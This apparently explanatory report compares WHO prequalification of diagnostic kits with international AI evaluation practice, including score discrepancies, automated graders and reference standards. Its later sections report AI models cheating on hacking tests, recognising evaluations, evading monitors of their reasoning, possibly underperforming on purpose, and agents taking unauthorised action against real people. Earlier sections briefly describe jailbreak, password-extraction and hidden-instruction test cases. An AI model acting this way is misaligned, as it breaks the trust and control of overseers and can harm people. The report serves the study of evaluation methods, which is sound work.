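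By the end of 2025 WHO had listed more than 1,700 health products, including vaccines, medicines and mosquito nets. Diagnostics make up a small part of the list, with 103 listed in March 2021. Listing makes a kit acceptable in principle to UN agencies, but buyers still have to check other things, such as whether the company can supply enough. Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification*, based on research in 2022, found that most international purchasing agencies made listing a key requirement for the types of product that WHO covers. Some governments also use the list when they spend their own money. According to WHO, prequalification supports billions of dollars of donor-funded purchases a year, nearly half of it for vaccines.

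These purchases give manufacturers a reason to go through a voluntary procedure, though a company that sells mainly to private pharmacies has less to gain.

After WHO lists a kit, a country's regulator usually still has to license it before the company can sell it there. Rethink Priorities conservatively estimates that this takes two years. To shorten the wait, WHO offers a collaborative registration procedure, in which national regulators reuse WHO's assessment. Kijo (2023) dates the start of this procedure to 2004 for vaccines and 2012 for medicines, with a pilot for diagnostics in 2019.

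The manufacturer of the HIV kit would first apply to a participating regulator, such as Ghana's, and agree to let WHO share its reports. The kit and the documents must be the same as those WHO assessed. WHO then gives the regulator its reports on the dossier, the factory inspection and the laboratory evaluation, in confidence. It also shares reports on later changes it has approved, according to WHO's *Q&A* (2023). The regulator deals directly with the manufacturer and makes its own decision. WHO's *Prequalification of In Vitro Diagnostics* (2024) lists a target of 90 days for that decision.

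The regulator therefore sees much more than the public does. It can check whether WHO's evidence applies to its own country, for example whether the samples came from similar populations, and can refuse to license the test if the evidence does not apply. It also does not have to repeat WHO's inspection or laboratory study, which it might not be able to afford.

As of 25 November 2024, WHO counted 35 national regulators taking part in its Collaborative Registration Procedure for diagnostics, 31 of them in Africa. Cisema's *MDA Join WHO Collaborative Registration Procedure (CRP)* (2026) reports that Malaysia joined on 3 February 2026. Rethink Priorities found that the procedure had cut the median registration time to 90 days, but at the time regulators used it mainly for medicines. The time saved for diagnostics could differ because fewer regulators have experience reviewing them.

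### Delay, cost and scope

Rethink Priorities describes time targets from a WHO plan for 2019 to 2023, which covered several kinds of health product. WHO generally allowed up to 30 days to check that a dossier was complete, then 270 days to review a full dossier or 100 days for an abridged one. It allowed 210 days for the first steps of an inspection, which could run alongside the review. An external assessment in 2019 found that the whole process usually took a year or less.

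Rethink Priorities could find no figures on how often WHO meets its targets. *Navigating complexity to improve global access*, a report by GHTC, an advocacy coalition for global health research, notes that WHO developed performance indicators for the programme in 2017 but had not published the data. The coalition also reports that manufacturers struggle to meet WHO's demands for evidence and to work out what a complete dossier should contain. It adds that some of WHO's outside consultants may not know the procedure for a particular type of product well.

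WHO replies that some delays arise because manufacturers struggle to meet international standards, which also increases the work for its staff. It advises companies on preparing dossiers, and it expects the 2026 reform and wider use of other regulators' reviews to speed up assessments. Since 2024 it has also assessed new products while still writing the guidelines that recommend them; previously it did one after the other. It is too early to judge whether the reform has made the process faster.

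The fees that WHO (2025) charges are modest for a large company:

| Fee | Amount |
|---|---|
| Full assessment | $17,000 |
| Abridged assessment | $8,000 |
| Assessment of a later change, where WHO decides a fee applies | $3,000 |
| Annual fee, once a product has been on the list for a year | $4,000 |

A company that went through a full assessment, paid five annual fees and made two chargeable changes would pay WHO $43,000. It would also pay for the laboratory evaluation and its own studies, which could cost much more. Rethink Priorities could not establish whether the fees discourage manufacturers from applying. They are most likely to discourage applications for products with few buyers, where a company cannot spread the cost over many sales.

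Manufacturers' fees cover only part of WHO's costs. Rethink Priorities estimated the whole programme's annual budget, including vaccines and medicines, at $30 million to $40 million in 2022. About half came from Unitaid, an international agency whose grants to the programme are limited to HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. The Gates Foundation provided about a fifth, and the fees covered roughly 30%.

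A 2016 estimate implies spending of about $5.5 million a year on diagnostics alone. If manufacturers had paid the current annual fee for each of the 103 products listed in 2021, the total would have been only $412,000. Assessment fees would have added to this, but the gap suggests that prequalification of diagnostics would have depended heavily on donors.

Depending on a few donors is also risky, because WHO might have to assess fewer products if one of them cut its grant. Money tied to three diseases makes it easier to assess tests for those diseases than for others. WHO acknowledges that the programme needs sustained funding. The Gates Foundation wants the programme to become self-sustaining and has reduced its contribution as income from fees has grown. Higher fees would make WHO less dependent on donors but more dependent on the manufacturers it assesses, and a shared body for testing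 AI would face the same trade-off.

The programme's scope is also narrow. In 2022, according to Rethink Priorities, it covered only about a tenth of the products on WHO's list of essential medicines. The diseases within its scope accounted for at most 48% of the world's burden of illness and early death. A company with a test for any other disease cannot apply, however good the test or great a particular country's need for it. WHO says it is expanding the programme, and in 2025 it took over the prequalification of condoms and intrauterine devices from another UN agency. Limited staffing may slow the expansion. Rethink Priorities understood in 2022 that a hiring freeze might be preventing WHO from adding products.

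### Has prequalification made tests better?

The 2019 external assessment, summarised by Rethink Priorities, estimated that prequalification had allowed donors to spend $3.5 billion on safe and effective products and to reach 400 million more patients a year. It also estimated that competition between listed manufacturers had saved 30 to 40 times what the programme cost. These benefits are large, even if the estimates are rough. But the estimates cover vaccines and medicines as well as diagnostics, and they measure spending, reach and prices, not whether products such as HIV kits became more accurate.

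WHO says the programme has significantly raised manufacturing standards in poorer countries. It reports that manufacturers in low- and middle-income countries now make more than 40% of prequalified medicines and 50% of prequalified vaccines. This suggests that many of these companies can meet international standards, but some might have improved anyway to sell to richer countries. WHO gives no equivalent figure for diagnostics.

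Prequalification probably has some effect on quality, because a company has to correct the faults that inspectors find and cannot resubmit a failed kit without changing the design. The strongest numerical evidence comes from WHO's earlier malaria programme, in which many kits improved between evaluations, though it had no comparison group. Prequalification might have similar effects, but it could also appear to work only because companies with good kits are the ones that apply. To find out, researchers could buy kits on the open market before and after their manufacturers applied, and test them on the same panel as kits from companies that never applied.

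## What happens when several AI evaluators test the same model?

Governments have begun to run interlaboratory comparisons for AI. In late 2024, evaluators from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore gave one model the same questions and compared the scores they got. The evaluators work for government bodies that belong to an international network, which started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

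After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) describes the renaming as one of a series of similar changes. Members also have their own aims. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), represents the US. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian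 influence.

### One model, three scores

For the pilot, the three institutes chose Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download the file of numbers that determines its behaviour. One test consisted of grade-school mathematics problems. Another checked reading comprehension and included questions that the text did not answer, to see whether the model would invent something. Models already did very well on such tests, but the institutes wanted to study their own methods more than the model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these results:

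| Evaluator | Mathematics, % correct | Reading comprehension, F1 score | Prompt for reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

In mathematics, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples, yet their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The institutes shared their code, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to two settings. One was output parsing, which is how software picks the final answer out of the model's text. The other was the limit on tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Software that accepts only "18"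 might mark "18 dollars" wrong, and a tight limit can cut the model off before it reaches an answer. After the institutes aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The change affected about 83 of the test's 1,319 problems.

The UK and US scores still differ by 1.6 points. Whether that is more than chance depends on the figures after the ± signs, which the Network did not define. They match the standard error, the usual measure of how far a score might vary by luck:

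standard error = √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For the UK, the formula gives √(0.948 × 0.052 ÷ 1,319), or 0.6 points, and for the US it gives 0.5. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 0.8 points. The gap is twice that, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in 20. A laboratory with a z-score of 2 would start looking for a cause.

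But the two institutes used the same questions, so neither could have had an easier set by luck. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST's overview of its report AI 800-3 from February 2026, distinguishes between how well a model does on one fixed set of questions and how well it would do on all questions of that kind. The formula above suits the second purpose and overstates the uncertainty for the first. In the pilot, the model got about 69 problems wrong in the UK's test and 47 in the US's. If it got 30 of the same problems wrong in both, the gap would be nearly three standard errors instead of two. The remaining difference is therefore probably real. The UK's worked examples, which apparently differed from the ones the other two institutes used, could explain it.

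The reading scores differed by up to 9.4 points, and here nobody had made a mistake. These are F1 scores, which combine precision, the share of the model's answer that is right, with recall, the share of the right answer that the model gave. The US team had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the others had kept theirs simple. All three scores are accurate for the prompts that produced them. But a buyer who sees that the UK scored one model at 73 and the US scored another at 80 might choose the second model even if the difference came entirely from the prompts.

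The Network suggested that evaluators report a range of scores for different prompts and agree on their methods before testing. It followed some of this advice in its next exercise. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that agreeing on the prompts for a cybersecurity test at the outset saved time that members had spent reconciling their results in the pilot.

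### Ten languages and an automated grader

The main part of that second exercise, completed in February 2025, tested whether models are as safe in other languages as they are in English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that the test used up to 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran these prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. A third model graded each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and people at the institutes then graded the answers too. The human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's.

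The automated grader often disagreed with people: on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, the rate was 5% or less. These percentages make the grader look better than it was, because most answers were acceptable and easy to grade. The Japanese team published a fuller breakdown for 400 prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property:

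| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, answers the grader also found unacceptable | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable answers the grader rejected | 0 | 0 |

If the human grades are the ground truth, the grader had a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of 51% for the first model and 37% for the second. It agreed with people on 95% of the second model's answers but missed 19 of the 30 unacceptable ones. An evaluator who relied on the grader would have reported that 10% of the first model's answers were unacceptable, while people put the figure at 20%.

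The grader's most common mistake was to accept an answer because it began with a warning, even though harmful content followed. In one French test, the model had instructions not to reveal the password "Delta012". It declined to give the password but added that the password was not "Delta012", and the grader concluded that the model had kept the secret.

The human grades were also an imperfect ground truth. For some languages, including Telugu, only one person graded the answers. French and English graders judged answers with similar content differently because they disagreed about how much detail would help an offender. Japanese graders could see which model had written an answer and what the automated grader had decided. If that swayed them, the real disagreement was larger than published.

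The prompts changed in translation. In Malay, a request to forge handwriting became a request to copy it, which sounds more innocent. The two versions are no longer the same sample, so a different answer in Malay doesn't necessarily mean the model's safeguards are weaker in that language. Vij and colleagues did find that the content of the answers differed in more than 80% of the cases where the English and non-English grades differed.

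The exercise was a limited interlaboratory comparison. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and only Japan and Australia repeated them, each in one language and with a slightly different computing set-up. The other members mainly translated prompts and graded answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's role as "extractive collaboration", because Kenya graded and analysed the Kiswahili answers but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. A member in that position could find mistakes in the grading but could not detect a fault in how Singapore ran the model.

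### Agents

The third exercise, also in 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task in several steps. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, in which two models used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Kenya had a larger role this time and wrote ten of the fraud tasks. A model passed if it behaved safely, for instance by refusing to look for a fake passport or by ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in a file it had to read.

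One model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a standard error of about four points, so small differences between languages could easily be due to chance. Weak agents also made safety hard to judge. In English, about 30% of attempts at harmless tasks failed for technical reasons, and some agents detected that the tools were not real.

*International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the Network's British member, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that two automated graders disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of the tasks on average. The rates for individual languages ranged from 15% to 41%. Agents are probably harder to grade than single answers because a grader has to follow a long series of actions. But the Network had also started to keep the automated grades separate from the sheet that people filled in, which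 could have raised the measured disagreement by removing a bias towards agreement. The models and tasks had changed too, so it is impossible to say how much each of these factors contributed.

The graders were usually too lenient. One mistake was treating a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In other cases the task was ambiguous and people disagreed, for example about whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

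The UK led the other part, on cybersecurity. Evaluators from the UK, the EU and Australia gave two open-weight models, labelled E and F, 119 hacking puzzles from two public test sets, Intercode and Cybench. The evaluators began with common settings and ten attempts per puzzle, then each varied different settings, so the exercise measured how much the settings mattered more than how well the evaluators agreed. The choice of test set made by far the largest difference. With the standard prompt, Model E solved about 68% of the Intercode puzzles and 11% of the Cybench puzzles, and Model F solved 57% and 8%.

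Most of the other changes had little effect on the scores. Doubling the limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt brought almost no extra successes, although AISI warns that a low limit could hide the abilities of stronger models. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, lowered the score of one model and hardly affected the other. (Seah and colleagues identify the affected model as E, and AISI's summary names F.)

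Some puzzles were faulty. The instructions for one referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search also found signs of technical faults, such as missing files or unresponsive services, in many other failed attempts. Organisers of proficiency testing guard against such faults by checking their tubes before posting them.

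### What the Network agreed in 2026

In February 2026, the Network published eight points of agreement in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Under these points, evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they start, and report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work. They should state how uncertain the results are, check the quality of their data, for instance by reading transcripts, and consider different languages and cultures. They should also prompt and set up the model in a way that suits the test's purpose, describe each evaluation separately, and explain the main findings so non-specialists can understand them.

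Members had not settled how much detail to publish about tests of dangerous abilities, how strictly a report should follow a template, or what to prioritize when money and time are short. They also left open whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, and how to test a whole AI product instead of the model inside it. Two evaluators could follow all eight agreed principles, which set no numerical targets, and still publish different scores.

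In July 2026, members met in Seoul and released more specific advice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The Network wrote it for outside evaluators who use existing tests and score them automatically. It builds on AI 800-2, a draft guide that NIST opened for comment in January 2026 and introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

The Network separates scoring from elicitation. Scoring should always use the same criteria and graders, because otherwise a comparison partly measures the graders. How far to standardise elicitation depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know which model works best with its standard prompt should give every model that prompt. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid needs to see the model's best performance, and a prompt that suits one model may not bring out another's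 abilities. By this rule, the pilot's parsing problem was a fault to remove, whereas the different reading scores could all be useful, provided each evaluator says how it prompted the model.

During elicitation, an evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompt until the score goes up may end up with a prompt that works only on those questions. The Network therefore advises evaluators to adjust the prompt on one part of a test and calculate the final score on the rest. It suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustment as a starting point. Scoring fewer questions makes the result less precise. If an evaluator keeps 50 of a test's 200 questions for the final score, a result of 80% has a standard error of nearly six percentage points, twice as much as with all 200.

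The guidance does not cover how to build a test or interpret the results. It also excludes tests of safeguards, most of what is specific to agents, studies of whether a model helps people do something they could not do otherwise, and tests of how a model tends to behave. Most of the Network's work in 2025 therefore falls outside it. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will next work on further guidance, especially on agents.

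The nearest thing to calibration in the guidance is its recommendation that evaluators compare early results with scores from the developer or other published evaluations, and investigate any large difference. This can reveal a damaged copy of a model or a fault in the software. It is less useful for finding the true score, because the developer may have used unusually generous settings or trained the model on the test questions. An evaluator that adjusted its method until its scores matched the developer's would copy any such error, as laboratories in England did when they judged their HbA1c results by the average of other users of the same analyser.

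### What could serve as a reference standard?

*Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman from the American centre, includes among the field's open questions how to compare or combine the results of different evaluations. Laboratory practice suggests one answer, though this is an inference and the Network has not planned it. An independent body could store an open-weight model that never changes, and every evaluator could run it alongside each new model.

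Percentages make the arithmetic awkward, because multiplying one by a correction factor can give a result above 100%. Odds, the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, avoid this:

calibrated odds = (new model's odds ÷ frozen model's odds) × agreed odds of the frozen model

Suppose the frozen model has an agreed score of 60%, which is odds of 1.5, and two evaluators each test a different new model:

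| | Evaluator X | Evaluator Y |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model's score | 50% (odds 1.0) | 60% (odds 1.5) |
| New model's score | 60% (odds 1.5) | 70% (odds 2.33) |
| New model's odds ÷ frozen model's odds | 1.5 | 1.56 |
| New model's calibrated score | 69% | 70% |

The new models seemed to be ten points apart, but nearly all of the gap came from the evaluators.

The calculation works only if an evaluator's methods affect both models equally, a condition laboratories call commutability. The cybersecurity exercise gives reason to doubt this. Model E had reached the token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, and Model F in 19%. Removing one of the agents' tools also hurt E more than F. A token limit that is too low could cut off a newer model that reasons at length but not an old frozen model that writes short answers. The frozen model would still get its agreed score, so that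 score would not reveal the problem.

A frozen model would therefore be more reliable for finding faults than for converting scores. Llama 3.1 did much the same job in the pilot, when three institutes ran it and discovered the parsing problem. The same file can give slightly different answers on different computer systems, so several evaluators would first have to run it repeatedly to establish a normal range. The model would also go out of date. Once tests became so hard that it got every question wrong, its score would be useless for checking the evaluator. Before then, the holder would have to run a stronger replacement alongside it, as WHO does with its standards.

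Researchers already use a fixed AI model as a statistical reference point. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) places 733 versions of AI models on one scale, on which GPT-4o from May 2024 has a value of zero. GPT-4o has results on tests from 2024 to 2026, so it helps connect older tests to newer ones. But the scale is calculated from existing scores, so it can't show whether the evaluator that produced them made a mistake.

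Another approach would use shared questions. Exam boards do this when they compare students who took different versions of a test, by including some of the same questions, called anchors, in each version. The usual method is item response theory, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. A common version is:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

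The value *a* measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. When *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a model one unit stronger has a 73% chance.

The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. If two evaluators each set zero at the average ability of the models they have tested, and the second tested weaker models, their zero points will differ. If the anchor questions have an average difficulty of −0.3 on the first evaluator's scale and 0.5 on the second's, subtracting 0.8 from the second evaluator's figures puts both on one scale, provided their units are the same size. This adjustment is called equating.

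Several recent papers use related methods to connect AI tests. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses models that answered several sets of questions as anchors. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) fits a separate curve to each test to put scores from different tests on a shared scale. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends item response theory for comparing models across versions of a test. It also warns that the theory assumes a model's answers to different questions are independent once its ability is known, which may not hold for some AI tests. NIST's AI 800-3 similarly estimates question difficulty from the results of 22 models. NIST presents this as a way to understand tests and measure uncertainty, not to correct for differences between evaluators.

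Item response theory needs the result for every question to estimate how hard each one is, but many evaluators publish only a total. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for releasing the detailed results. It also points out that the simpler forms of the theory assume that a single ability explains the answers, an assumption evaluators have to check. If one model is better at algebra and another at geometry, their order will depend on the mix of questions. Equating cannot correct that, just as a conversion factor could not make two COVID-19 antibody kits rank patients in the same order.

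Anchor questions alone would also not reveal a faulty evaluator. If an evaluator's software marked correct answers as wrong, every model it tested would look weaker, and nobody could tell the fault from a real weakness unless another evaluator had tested one of the same models. Comparing evaluators would therefore require both shared questions and a shared model, as the pilot had.

Automated graders may be easier to calibrate than whole evaluations. The Network advises evaluators to check a grader against human judgements on a representative sample. A shared body could go further, though this too is an inference, and keep one collection of stored answers for all evaluators. Several people would grade the answers without seeing the automated grader's verdicts or the names of the models. Each evaluator would then run its own grader on the collection and publish the grader's sensitivity and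 specificity. Stored answers do not change with token limits or temperature, which avoids much of the difficulty with a frozen model, but the body would have to keep adding answers from newer models. The collection would also have to be large. With 81 unacceptable Japanese answers from the first model, the grader's sensitivity could only be estimated as between about 40% and 61%. Estimating it to within five percentage points either way would take nearly 400 unacceptable answers in each language.

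## How is an AI model unlike a diagnostic test?

A frozen model or a shared collection of graded answers would help evaluators only if AI models are enough like test kits for laboratory methods to work on them, and the two differ in several ways.

### What does the test measure?

A malaria kit detects a particular protein that a chemist can identify exactly, but nobody can define "reasoning" or "safety" that precisely. Two evaluators might both publish a reasoning score when one has tested school mathematics and the other logic puzzles. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the concept it is named after. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue, Ong et al., 2025), which followed a conference of more than 100 participants, judged that current AI tests often have weak construct validity, especially for abstract ideas such as deception. It also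 questioned whether scores reflect real ability more than skill at taking tests, and whether results hold in everyday use.

However, COVID-19 antibody tests also began with an arbitrary unit. It was useful because laboratories could observe a shared effect, neutralisation, without knowing exactly which antibodies a sample contained. Evaluators could likewise measure something a model does, such as finding a certain kind of fault in a program, without defining "reasoning". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, already has a unit of this sort. A model's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a person.

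This reply works for narrow abilities but is weaker for broad ones, because choosing an arbitrary unit sets its size without defining what it measures. COVID-19 kits that detected different antibodies still ranked patients differently after calibration, and two "safety" tests that cover different behaviour would likewise rank models differently.

### One use or many?

Before WHO evaluates an HIV kit, the manufacturer has to say what the kit detects, in which kinds of sample, and who will use it. A laboratory then checks those claims. But a company may sell the same AI model to programmers, nurses and teachers, and a criminal may use it in a way the company forbids.

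Evaluators respond by running many tests. Gray Swan, an AI security company, published 17 of them in December 2026, covering nine areas of risk, in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Not every model has taken every test: OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had 16 results and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had eight. More tests also mean more false alarms. If a safe model had a 5% chance of failing each of 17 independent tests through bad luck, it would have a 58% chance of failing at least one:

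1 − 0.95¹⁷ = 0.58

A shared evaluation body could limit its verdict to a stated use, such as summarising patients' notes in English. That would help a hospital that knows what it wants the model for, but it would be of little help to a government worried about misuse, because nobody can list every harmful thing a model might help someone do.

### Models that change during testing

WHO tests a kit only after its design is final. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an AI model that was updated during the testing period. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, got access to the model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. It received updated versions on 6 November and sent OpenAI its final report a week later. OpenAI released the model to the public on 17 November.

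The testing changed the product. SecureBio found that an early variant, with one layer of safeguards switched off, rarely refused a certain kind of dangerous request. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full safeguards intended for the public had refused throughout. This is a good outcome, like a manufacturer improving a malaria kit after a poor result, but it also means a finding can be out of date within weeks. Some early reviewers had complained that the same model got stuck in loops or stopped before finishing a task. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026), OpenAI believes some of them missed last-minute improvements.

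Developers also release new versions quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, is dated 3 September. OpenAI then published two more safety documents for models in the same family, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 26 October. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. WHO's targets have allowed up to 270 days to review a full dossier. A review of GPT-6 Astra that began on 3 September and took that long would end in late May 2027.

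The software around a model matters too. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, sets out what a score depends on. In simplified form:

score = f(ability; test version, prompts and tools, computing budget, grader) + chance

The score can move when any item in the brackets changes, even if the model's ability stays the same.

Most of this is a record-keeping problem. An evaluator can publish every item in the formula, and can identify an open-weight model by its checksum, a short code that is calculated from the model's file and changes if anyone alters the file. A shared body could copy WHO's rule that companies must ask before changing a listed product, and could retest a model after any large change. SecureBio's four days suggest that retesting a model is also faster than retesting a kit. But a developer normally keeps its best models on its own computers,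 so outsiders depend on the company to tell them when something has changed.

### Models that recognise a test

A diagnostic kit reacts the same way to a sample from a patient and a sample from WHO. AI models may behave differently in a test than in ordinary work, and they sometimes cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers tests of hacking ability. AISI counted an action as cheating if it broke the rules or went outside the task's scope to take a shortcut to the goal. Every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted. When asked about it afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

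Cheating can badly distort a score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of hacking tasks. On average they passed 41.5% of them, but only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes came from cheating. The strictest instructions not to cheat reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more than before.

The rate also varies enormously between models. In Gray Swan's test, agents carry out ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker:

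| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These rates cannot be compared with AISI's because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ. But such a wide range suggests that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models. AISI reached a similar view after finding no clear trend between cheating rates and models' ability across developers.

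OpenAI reported in its November system card that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model at the top of the table, showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, expects evaluations to become more misleading over time for this reason. Nothing shows that recognizing the evaluation lowered the model's score in Gray Swan's test. Still, a low rate of cheating is weaker evidence of honesty if the model might have known it was being watched. OpenAI says of GPT-6 Astra that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

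A model can recognise a test without understanding it. The news site Forkast describes an assessment in which a model tried to game the evaluation but, in about 70% of samples, was completely wrong about what the evaluation measured.

Laboratory staff can also perform differently when they know they are being tested. Laboratories made far fewer mistakes with blood-lead samples that they knew were tests than with disguised ones. In this respect, a model is more like a laboratory's staff than a diagnostic kit, and evaluators can similarly disguise test tasks as real work. But a new model may be much better than the last at spotting disguised tests, whereas a technician is unlikely to improve much from one year to the next.

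A model's ability to recognize a test weakens some conclusions more than others. Misbehavior still counts as a failure, even if the model appears to know that it is being tested. A high score on a test of ability is also good evidence, provided that the model did not cheat. It is less reliable to conclude that a model is safe because it behaved well, or harmless because it scored badly, since it could be behaving well only for the test or underperforming on purpose.

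Evaluators can look for cheating. AISI uses an automated monitor and has people read the transcripts behind its published results. To its knowledge, no model has cheated in those results without being caught. But AISI treats the monitor's counts as minimums and warns that stronger models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect. Checking also takes time. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

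Unlike a kit, an AI model can also harm people outside the laboratory. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how they found that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A body that tests such models needs the kind of containment that laboratories use for dangerous germs.

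### Tests that wear out

FrontierMath is a collection of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score on its hardest tier rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The later score is on a revised version of the tier, which makes the two figures slightly less comparable but could hardly explain a rise of more than 90 points. With scores this high, the tier is nearly useless for telling the best models apart.

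Reference panels last longer than AI benchmarks. With replacement samples, WHO's malaria panel could still separate good kits from poor ones after ten years, even though many kits had improved. The first COVID-19 antibody standard ran out much sooner, but only because demand was high. WHO could replace it with similar plasma.

A very high score also means something different in medicine than in AI evaluation. A malaria kit that detects every sample does all that a clinic needs, because the disease sets a fixed requirement. Many AI tests have no such limit, as developers keep trying to build more capable models. Where a fixed requirement does exist, a test can still be informative after models score near the maximum. If a government wants to know whether models can do a certain dangerous task, a score of 98% shows that they can. However, the government can no longer use the test to show that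 the next model cannot.

One remedy is to write harder tests and connect them to the old ones, as WHO does when it calibrates a new standard against its predecessor. Costa shows that this is hard with few models. METR revised its time-horizon test, and seven models in his sample had results on both versions. If one model's time horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.6. Old results therefore can't be reliably converted into new ones by adding or multiplying by a constant. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion of this kind would take roughly 23 to 31 models tested on both versions, chosen to cover the full range of scores. An evaluator that plans ahead could test that many, but only while the old test still separates the models.

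### Where AI is easier to test

Other differences make AI evaluation easier. The holder of an open-weight model can send every evaluator an exact copy, which never runs out, needs no refrigeration and does not degrade in transit. Organisers of proficiency testing spend much of their effort checking that sample tubes are alike and survive the journey. AI evaluators have a smaller version of this task, because the same model file can give slightly different answers on different computer systems.

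Evaluators can also separate the parts of an AI model in ways that would ruin a diagnostic kit. SecureBio tested the same underlying model with different combinations of safeguards, which showed how much each layer of safeguards contributed.

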